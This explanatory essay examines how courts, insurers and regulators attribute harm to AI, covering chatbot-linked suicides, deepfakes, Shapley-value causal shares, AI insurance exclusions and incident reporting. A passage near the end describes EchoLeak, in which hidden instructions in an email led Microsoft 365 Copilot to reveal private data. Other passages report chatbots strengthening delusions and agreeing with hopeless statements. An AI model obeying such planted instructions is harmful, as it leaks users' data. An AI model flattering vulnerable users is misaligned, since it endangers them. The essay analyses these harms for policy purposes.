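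Political deepfakes were much more common by 2026. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes their spread before the midterm elections. The increase is some evidence that price matters, since impressionists and video editors were available all along. The substitutes for newer fakes may also cost more. Almost anyone can hire an impressionist, but a realistic video of a senator saying something she never said would once have needed a skilled effects team. The 2024 finding may therefore not hold for 2026 fakes, and someone would have to repeat the cost estimates to find out.

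The choice of counterfactual also matters for the law. Most of the state laws that The American Prospect discusses only require political actors to disclose their use of AI, so a campaign could comply by hiring an impressionist to deceive voters in the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that exaggerated accounts of AI's effect on elections could lead to poor policy and themselves reduce trust in democracy.

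### How many ChatGPT users are at risk of suicide

For suicide, unlike ransomware, an AI company has published usage figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the first figure to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week.

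That is a very large number of people in possible danger, but it does not show that ChatGPT endangered any of them. People had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some now write about them to ChatGPT. The figure also counts conversations, not suicide attempts or deaths.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when something is rare. It also has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%.

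A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given his own estimate in an interview. Fortune (2025) reports that he started from roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10% of the people who died had used ChatGPT. On that assumption, about 1,500 people a week might have talked to it and still killed themselves. He said, "We probably didn't save their lives."

Altman's starting figure is close to the World Health Organization's estimate of about 720,000 suicides a year, or nearly 14,000 a week. But his calculation only assigns ChatGPT's users a share of the world's suicides, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers their suicide rate. Many of the 1,500 may never have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, and the count leaves out anyone whom a conversation saved.

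### A billion users and 90,000 deaths

The World Health Organization's figure works out to about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and, without them, would die by suicide at that rate. Then 90,000 users a year would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Now suppose using a chatbot raises the risk by 5%.

| Among a billion users, per year | Suicides |
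|---|---|
| Without any effect of AI | 90,000 |
| With a 5% higher risk | 94,500 |
| Extra deaths | 4,500 |

If chatbots only add to the risk, and do so evenly, AI is responsible for 4,500 of 94,500 deaths, or one in 21. For each person who died, the probability that they would have lived without the chatbot is less than 5%. A court that looked only at these rates would attribute none of the deaths to AI, because no single death was more likely than not due to it. A journalist who counted every user's death as an AI death would report 94,500, which is 21 times the number AI caused.

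Both mistakes are large. The first matters despite the low percentage, because an extra 4,500 deaths a year would be a serious public health problem.

The extra risk need not fall evenly, either. Suppose it falls entirely on 1% of users, who would otherwise have died at the ordinary rate. Among those 10 million people, AI raises the number of deaths from 900 to 5,400. The overall increase is still 5%, but the probability that AI made the difference in a death within this group is five in six. If these users were already at ten times the ordinary risk, 9,000 of them would have died anyway, and the same 4,500 extra deaths would put the probability at only one in three. A plaintiff's chat logs and medical history can therefore matter far more than the average effect.

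### What health records and surveys show

To replace the invented 5% with a real figure, researchers would need to know how often similar people die when they use chatbots and when they don't. The available studies mostly count people who used a chatbot and became ill, which shows only that the two occurred together.

The largest search of health records comes from Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The notes of 126 patients contained one of these terms. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have made the illness worse in 38 cases, most often by strengthening delusions. Six of these cases involved suicidality or self-harm. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such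 as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from 38 cases in 54,000, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, thinks many more cases went unrecorded. The researchers stress that they did not show a causal link, since nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot.

The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless treated the study as a causal finding. Its record, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), cites the 54,000 patients and includes an automated explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". This is the same mistake as in the ransomware paper, which treated AI as the cause merely because it was present.

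A smaller set of records has a similar limit. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first episode. Chatbots may be especially dangerous for people who are just becoming ill, or people in a first episode may be younger and use chatbots more. The 61% therefore needs to be compared with the share of first episodes among the centre's other patients with psychosis.

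Volunteered reports are even less representative. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm linked to chatbots, of which 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. People who weren't harmed had little reason to respond, so these reports can show how harm might happen but can't be used to estimate its frequency.

Surveys compare people who use AI more with people who use it less. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people, about 10% of whom used AI at least daily. More frequent users reported modestly more symptoms of depression, according to HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* (2026). Among people aged 45 to 64, daily users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Perlis and colleagues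 caution that their data cannot establish causation.

Poor mental health probably also leads some people to use AI more. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026) reports a survey of young Americans in which a fifth had asked chatbots for mental health advice. The odds of having done so were 1.89 times as high for those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed people over time, in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

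Even a little of this can produce a false result. Suppose some people have ten times the suicide risk of everyone else, and they make up 5% of non-users but 5.8% of users. Users would then die by suicide about 5% more often than non-users, even if chatbots had no effect. A study would have to measure people's earlier risk extremely well to distinguish this difference from the 5% in the illustration.

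National trends are also hard to interpret. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that the US suicide rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before modern chatbots, and has stayed near its record high. A further rise could have the same causes as the earlier one, and chatbots could have caused some deaths even if the rate fell.

So the effect on deaths is unknown. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (August 2026) reached that conclusion about young people in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. They found that most research tests chatbots with single messages written by researchers, whereas real teenagers often hint at their plans or reveal them gradually, which chatbots handle much worse.

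### Deaths that chatbots may prevent

The illustration so far assumes that chatbots never save anyone, which is unlikely for a product that so many people turn to in distress. Someone who would otherwise have told nobody might write to a chatbot and take its advice to call a friend or a crisis line. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) points out that many of these users have never had treatment, so the alternative to the chatbot may be no help at all.

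Once chatbots can both cause and prevent deaths, the total reveals only the difference between the two.

| Deaths AI causes | Deaths AI prevents | Suicides among a billion users | Change from 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 0 | 94,500 | 4,500 more |
| 14,500 | 10,000 | 94,500 | 4,500 more |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | None |
| 5,000 | 9,500 | 85,500 | 4,500 fewer |

The first two rows look identical in any comparison of death rates, but AI causes more than three times as many deaths in the second. In the last row, chatbots save lives on balance but still cause 5,000 deaths. Banning them would lead to 4,500 more deaths a year, while correcting the harmful replies without losing the helpful ones would prevent 5,000. A government that knew only the net effect could easily choose the wrong policy.

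The evidence that AI protects people is also weak. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental health chatbot that can bring in clinicians, cites a few studies in which specialised AI tools improved people's symptoms. But most people use general chatbots, and improved symptoms do not show that a tool helps people survive a crisis.

Tests of chatbots' responses give reasons for doubt. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that chatbots notice distress well but often fail to refer people to help. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots roughly matched experts at very low and very high risk but could not distinguish the levels in between.

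OpenAI reported that in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated, and nobody has shown how many deaths better answers prevent. If most of the corrected answers went to people who would have survived anyway, the effect on deaths could be small.

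### Studies that could separate harm from protection

The most direct study would randomly give some people a chatbot and not others, then count suicides. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 9 to 9.45 per 100,000, it would need about 96 million people in each group for a year. Counting suicide attempts would reduce that to just under 5 million per group if attempts are 20 times as common as deaths and AI raises both by the same proportion, but this is still far larger than any trial of this kind.

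A company could more realistically vary one feature of a chatbot among people already at risk. Suppose OpenAI is unsure whether a new way of connecting users to a crisis line works better than its current one, and randomly assigns one version to each user whose messages suggest suicidal intent. If 0.5% of those users would die within a year, about 400,000 people per group would be enough to detect a one-tenth reduction in deaths. OpenAI has that many such users. It would also need a lawful way to match them with death records, and independent reviewers who could stop the trial if one version proved worse.

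Such a trial would compare two versions of ChatGPT, so it could not show how many people would be alive without ChatGPT, but it could separate harm from protection better than a trial of the whole product. In one trial, researchers could test a stronger referral to human help. If deaths fell, the referrals would be protective. In another, they could test a version less inclined to agree with hopeless statements. If deaths fell there too, the old tendency to agree had been doing harm.

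To estimate the effect of having a chatbot at all, researchers could follow a large group of people over several years. They would need to record each person's mental health before heavy use began and, with consent, link chat logs to hospital and death records. They could then check whether a person's condition worsened before or after their use increased. They could also compare the same person in different weeks, which controls for stable differences between people, such as family history. This comparison would not correct for people writing more once a crisis has started.

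Sudden changes to a chatbot avoid that problem because users do not choose when they happen. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared the mood of posts in an online community for people with AI partners before and after the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines reactions to such disruptions on several platforms. Researchers could compare emergency visits for self-harm in the same way, ideally when a company introduces a change in different regions at different times. They would have to allow for grief over a lost companion, which might briefly raise the number of visits even if the old version had been harming its users.

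## How the tests compare across the cases

Nobody has run the studies that could show how many deaths chatbots cause and how many they prevent. Courts, regulators and database editors still have to decide, using the tests and evidence they have. In the last column of the table, "too high" means the method probably overstates AI's part in the harm, and "too low" means it probably understates it.

| Case | Counterfactual | Standard of proof | Result | Likely error |
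|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The event without the AI, or without its action or omission | Harm probably absent or different, on at least one source's account | 1,600 incidents | Too high for publicised events, too low for harms nobody reports |
| Minab strike | None agreed | Mostly anonymous officials' accounts | From "reportedly implicated" to "main cause" | Probably too high for Claude, unclear for Maven |
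| Key Largo crash | A car with better safeguards | More likely than not | 33% of the fault to Tesla | Unclear |
| Tempe crash | What would have prevented the crash | Investigators' judgement | Operator's inattention, with Uber and Arizona contributing | Too low for the software |
| ChatGPT death lawsuits | A safer ChatGPT | More likely than not | No ruling on causation | Too low if a family has only group rates |
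| Active Site trial | The internet without AI | P value below 0.05 | No significant difference | Too low, since the trial would usually miss a doubling |
| Company thresholds | Often older tools or models | The company's own judgement | Extra safeguards for models that help enough | Too low if the baseline rises with each release |
| California's SB 53 | Sources other than foundation models | A foreseeable and material risk | Developers publish and follow a framework | Too low once AI output spreads to public websites |
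| EU triage example | A correct ranking | The company must disprove the link | The company pays in full | Too high |
| Ransomware paper | None | A label on the criminal group | 80.83% of attacks | Far too high |
| Election deepfakes | The same content made without AI | Reviewers' cost estimates | Cheap to reproduce | Too low, since some people would not have paid |
| Suicides among chatbot users | Similar people without chatbots | No adequate data | Unknown | Either way |

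People tend to overestimate AI's contribution when they count its mere presence as evidence, as in the ransomware paper, and to underestimate it when they have to prove a difference from little data, as in the laboratory trial.

### Different purposes need different answers

Some of the variation is reasonable, because people use these tests for different purposes. In the earlier example, 6 in 100 patients suffer an injury with a prescribing tool and 4 in 100 without it. Suppose the tool never prevents an injury.

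An accident investigator would study all six injuries, since even an injury that would have happened without the tool might reveal a weakness in the tool or in the hospital's checks. A court that had only the rates would compensate nobody, because the probability that the tool caused any given injury is one third. A legal system that aimed to give the vendor the right incentive to improve the tool would make the vendor pay for two injuries on average, regardless of which two. A forecaster would also use the figure of two per hundred, multiplying it by the number of patients who will use the tool.

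*Causation and Forseeability*, a survey by Ben-Shahar (1999), distinguishes retrospective causation, judged after the harm, from prospective causation, judged before it. Compensation depends mostly on retrospective causation, while deterrence and forecasting depend on how much someone's conduct raised the risk beforehand.

Mistakes also have different consequences. If investigators list a factor that made no difference, somebody may waste time fixing it, but if a court makes the same mistake, a company pays for an injury it did not cause.

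A figure produced for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. The Key Largo jury assigned 33% of the fault for one crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Multiplying that share by the number of crashes that involve Autopilot would not give the number that Autopilot causes.

### Why causal shares need not add up to 100%

When two causes were both necessary for a harm, such as an outdated record and an AI tool that together led to an overdose, the but-for test attributes 100% of the harm to each, for a total of 200%. It attributes 0% to each when either would have been enough by itself, as with the tool's recommendation and the senior colleague's note.

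The totals also aren't always whole multiples of the damage. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives an example in which two firms emit 15 and 25 units of pollution, and the damage is the square of the total, 1,600. Without the smaller polluter the damage would have been 625, so that firm caused 975. Without the larger one it would have been 225, so that firm caused 1,375. The two amounts add up to 2,350, or 147% of the damage.

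The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the harm into shares that always add up to the total. It is calculated by introducing the causes one at a time, recording how much harm each adds, and averaging over every possible order. With two causes, the second adds all the harm if both are necessary, and the first adds all of it if each is sufficient. Each cause comes first in half of the orders, so its share is one half in both situations.

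| | But-for share of each cause | Shapley share of each cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two necessary causes | 100% | 50% |
| Two sufficient causes | 0% | 50% |

For the two polluters, the Shapley shares are 600 and 1,000, which add up to 1,600.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the method to people who have jointly harmed someone. With n people, the share of person i is

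share of i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum covers every group S that includes i, where s is the size of S and v(S) is the harm that would have occurred if only its members had acted wrongly.

In one of their examples, three firms poison a salmon pond. The fish die if the pond receives more than 75 units of chemicals, and the firms pour in 50, 30 and 30. Only the largest polluter passes the but-for test, although its 50 units alone would not have killed the fish. Its Shapley share is two thirds, and each of the other firms has one sixth. The hospital case has the same structure if the stale record was necessary and either the tool's recommendation or the colleague's note was enough to complete the error. The record's share is then two thirds, and the tool's is one sixth.

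Ferey and Dehez defend the method as the only rule with four properties. The shares cover the whole harm, somebody who never makes a difference pays nothing, and people in identical positions pay the same. Finally, if the same people cause two separate harms, dividing each harm and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the total.

However, the method needs more counterfactuals than the but-for test. Three actors form seven possible groups and ten form 1,023, but only the harm from the full group actually happened. Suppose an investigator of the Minab strike lists the outdated record, Maven's recommendation and the reviewers' approval, and knows that the record and the approval were necessary. Maven's share is zero if those two would have led to the strike without it, and one third if they would not have. The formula cannot determine which is right, and the public evidence does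 not settle it.

The shares also depend on how the investigator divides up the actors. If the record and the tool were both necessary for an overdose, each gets half of the harm. If the investigator instead treats the tool's developer and the company that installed it as separate necessary causes, the record, the developer and the company each get a third. The tool's side then has two thirds of the harm for the same overdose.

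The Shapley value also doesn't measure blame. If a chatbot's encouragement and a gunman's decision were both necessary for a shooting, each has a share of one half, yet hardly anyone would consider them equally to blame. In the Key Largo case, the jury was comparing fault and assigned Tesla 33%, which made its part of the compensation $42.57 million. If Autopilot's defect and McGee's inattention were both necessary, an equal split would have raised that to $64.5 million.

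A companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez 2016), accounts for fault by weighting the formula. This matches the Restatement, which divides the harm first by causation, where possible, and then by responsibility. With weights of 33 and 67, the formula reproduces the Key Largo verdict, but someone has to choose those weights first, and that is the judgement the jury had to make.

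### When liability deters too little

The choice of causal test can also affect how careful companies are. Suppose that a careless release by either of two AI developers would be enough for the same attack, which would do $100 million in damage. Proper safeguards cost each company $30 million, and a developer is liable for an attack it caused. Under the but-for test, a developer that expects its rival to be careless has no financial reason to buy safeguards, since it would owe nothing either way. If it expects its rival to be careful, it would owe the full $100 million for carelessness, so it buys the safeguards. The two companies could settle into both being careful or both being careless.

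Earlier economic work had shown that the careful outcome is always possible. Lando and Schweizer proved that a careless outcome can also exist when the harms added by each party do not sum to the total. Under the Shapley value, each careless developer would owe $50 million, so buying safeguards would be cheaper whatever the rival did. The NESS test also restores the incentive to take care, because it counts both developers as causes. These results hold when the parties act at the same time, but AI companies can often see what a rival has released before deciding.

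Small increases in risk that affect many people cause a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 users of a product would be injured even without a flaw in it, and the flaw adds more injuries. Each injury costs $200,000, and courts have only the injury rates as evidence.

| | Flaw adds 250 injuries | Flaw adds 1,500 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the flaw caused a given injury | 20% | 60% |
| Harm from the flaw | $50 million | $300 million |
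| Company pays under the more-likely-than-not rule | $0 | $500 million |
| Company pays in proportion to the probability | $50 million | $300 million |

If fixing the smaller flaw costs $30 million, the company has no financial reason to do it under the more-likely-than-not rule, even though the fix would prevent $50 million of harm. With the larger flaw, the company pays for 1,000 injuries it did not cause.

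In the last row of the table, liability is proportional, so each victim receives the loss multiplied by the probability that the company caused it. Shavell's *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1983) analysed uncertainty about whether a company or a background cause was responsible, and about which of several parties was responsible. He concluded that, subject to important qualifications, proportional liability is better than every other rule and leads to the best behaviour for society. How much the choice of rule matters depends on the type of case and on whether liability is strict or requires negligence.

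The same approach would change the outcome in the European triage example, in which 100 patients each have a 45% probability that a correct ranking would have saved their leg. If each has lost €300,000, each would receive €135,000. The company would pay €13.5 million in total, which equals the combined loss of the 45 patients it actually harmed.

But no patient would receive the right amount. The 45 who would have avoided amputation with a correct ranking would get less than half of their losses, and the other 55 would be compensated for an amputation they would have needed anyway. Someone who thinks a lawsuit should repair a particular wrong will see that as 100 errors. Proportional liability also brings many more small claims into court, and fees for lawyers and experts could use up much of the money.

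Proportional liability also requires a believable probability, which nobody has for chatbots and suicide. In the earlier illustration, where chatbots cause 5,000 deaths and prevent 9,500, a court that calculated the company's share from overall death rates would charge it nothing. If the court could identify the deaths the chatbots caused and charged the company for all of them, the company might withdraw a product that saves lives on balance. Proportional liability therefore seems best suited to harms with good data on both groups and few offsetting benefits, and not many AI harms are like that yet.

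### Insurance that excludes anything "arising out of" AI

Businesses buy liability insurance to pay for harm they do to others. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that such policies used to cover losses involving AI because they did not mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The wording quoted in PropertyCasualty360 (2025) defines generative AI as any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". An insurer could argue that even a triage tool's ranking is a response.

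US courts interpret "arising out of" differently from state to state. In a 2017 asbestos case, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the phrase requires but-for causation in an exclusion governed by Pennsylvania law. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, required only an "incidental relationship" and treated the phrase as much broader than "caused by". New York courts look for "some causal relationship" and focus more on the general nature of the activity than on the precise cause of the accident.

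Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot to estimate the materials for a deck, and the deck later collapses because a worker left out half the bolts. If the estimate was correct, and the contractor would have reached the same one by hand, the collapse fails the but-for test and the exclusion should not apply in Pennsylvania. In Texas, the insurer could argue that the estimate was a sufficient connection. If the estimate had listed too few bolts, the exclusion would probably apply in both states, even if the worker and an inspector should have noticed. The insurer would then pay nothing, even though a jury might put only a tenth of the fault on the estimate.

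This worry is already practical. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them in force by 31 July. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. It covers filings with state regulators rather than policies, so it does not show how many businesses have lost cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in July one of the people who wrote the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and that no leading court case had interpreted them.

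The insurer Berkley goes further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. The exclusion, as reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, even covers a business's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A company that paid a scammer's AI-written invoice might therefore have a claim refused although it had never used AI itself. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) describes exclusions for claims "in any way involving" a business's use of generative AI, wording that barely requires causation.

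Insurers have a reason to be cautious. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices, producing thousands of claims at once. But the contractor's single estimate poses no such danger. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026), written for policyholders, suggests negotiating exceptions for incidental use and argues that courts should read exclusions narrowly. An exclusion limited to losses that would not have happened without the AI would leave the contractor covered whenever the estimate was right, while still protecting the insurer in many cases like that of the camera.

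This also affects injured people, because a small contractor without insurance may be unable to pay them. Rosanes found no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers, though a few specialist AI policies exist. Some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

### Regulating by incident counts

A regulator who treats incident counts as risk rates can overestimate some risks and underestimate others. Suppose one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents in 100 million conversations and a smaller rival has 10 in 5 million. The larger chatbot has four times as many incidents, but the rival has five times as many per conversation. A regulator who went by the count might restrict the safer product, and its users might then move to the more dangerous one.

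Comparing rates alone can also be misleading. Halving the rate of harm would prevent 20 incidents at the larger company but only five at the smaller one, so the larger company may still deserve attention first.

### Evidence that would help

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing the web or running code. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and "cognitive errors" in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The paper does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

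One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public record shows that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognized that they weren't and complied anyway. Engineers would need to fix different things in each case, and only the logs could show which one occurred.

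Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete records of inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool use, along with the exact model version and settings, so investigators can rerun the incident. Public reports could leave out private details. The reasoning text is imperfect evidence because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

How long logs are kept matters a great deal. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. But in Allmendinger and colleagues' data, an incident typically reached a database 117 days after the harm began. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer once an investigation starts, and from the outset in risky settings, such as when an agent handles someone's money.

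Such logs would help most with Minab, where they could show whether planners chose the school because Maven recommended it, and whether Claude handled any document about the site. In the triage case, they could help prove a defect, but not what the doctor would have done with a correct ranking. They would add less in *Raine*, where the court already has extensive chat logs and the main uncertainty is how Adam would have responded to different replies.

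Databases could list each contributing factor separately, with the evidence for it and a judgement on whether the harm would have happened without it. Aviation investigators already classify causes at several levels, from an organisation's procedures down to an individual's mistake. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, which a coarse classification could record as the same kind of failure.

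For Minab, such a list would replace the description of AI as the main cause. It could include the outdated entry as a probable but-for cause, Maven's recommendation as unresolved, and the staffing cuts as a possible contributor. The Tempe report already has such a list, but a separate entry for the software would have made the software's failure to recognise Herzberg harder to overlook.

Companies could publish exposure data, meaning how much people use each system and under what conditions. Miles driven with Autopilot, broken down by road type, would make Tesla's crash statistics far more informative. Each company's counts of conversations by age group would improve the estimates for chatbots and self-harm. A count of all ransomware attacks, with evidence of how each was carried out, would have immediately discredited the 80% claim. Exposure data would help little with Minab, because Maven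 supported nearly all the US strikes.

Regulators also need to know what share of harms gets reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. An analyst can use such a figure to correct a count for missing reports. No comparable figure exists for the AI databases.

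The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Similar confidential programmes for AI could collect near misses that never reach the press, such as a pharmacist catching an overdose that a prescribing tool had recommended. They might also have helped before the Minab strike, if staff had used them to warn that colleagues were relying on Maven to catch old intelligence, and if someone had acted on the warning.

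People are less likely to report their own mistakes if the reports can lead to fines, but a family suing over a death needs evidence that it can use in court. Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including nuclear power and medicine, and found that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability. They suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one where companies share safety lessons and another where the public can report harms and prompt an audit.
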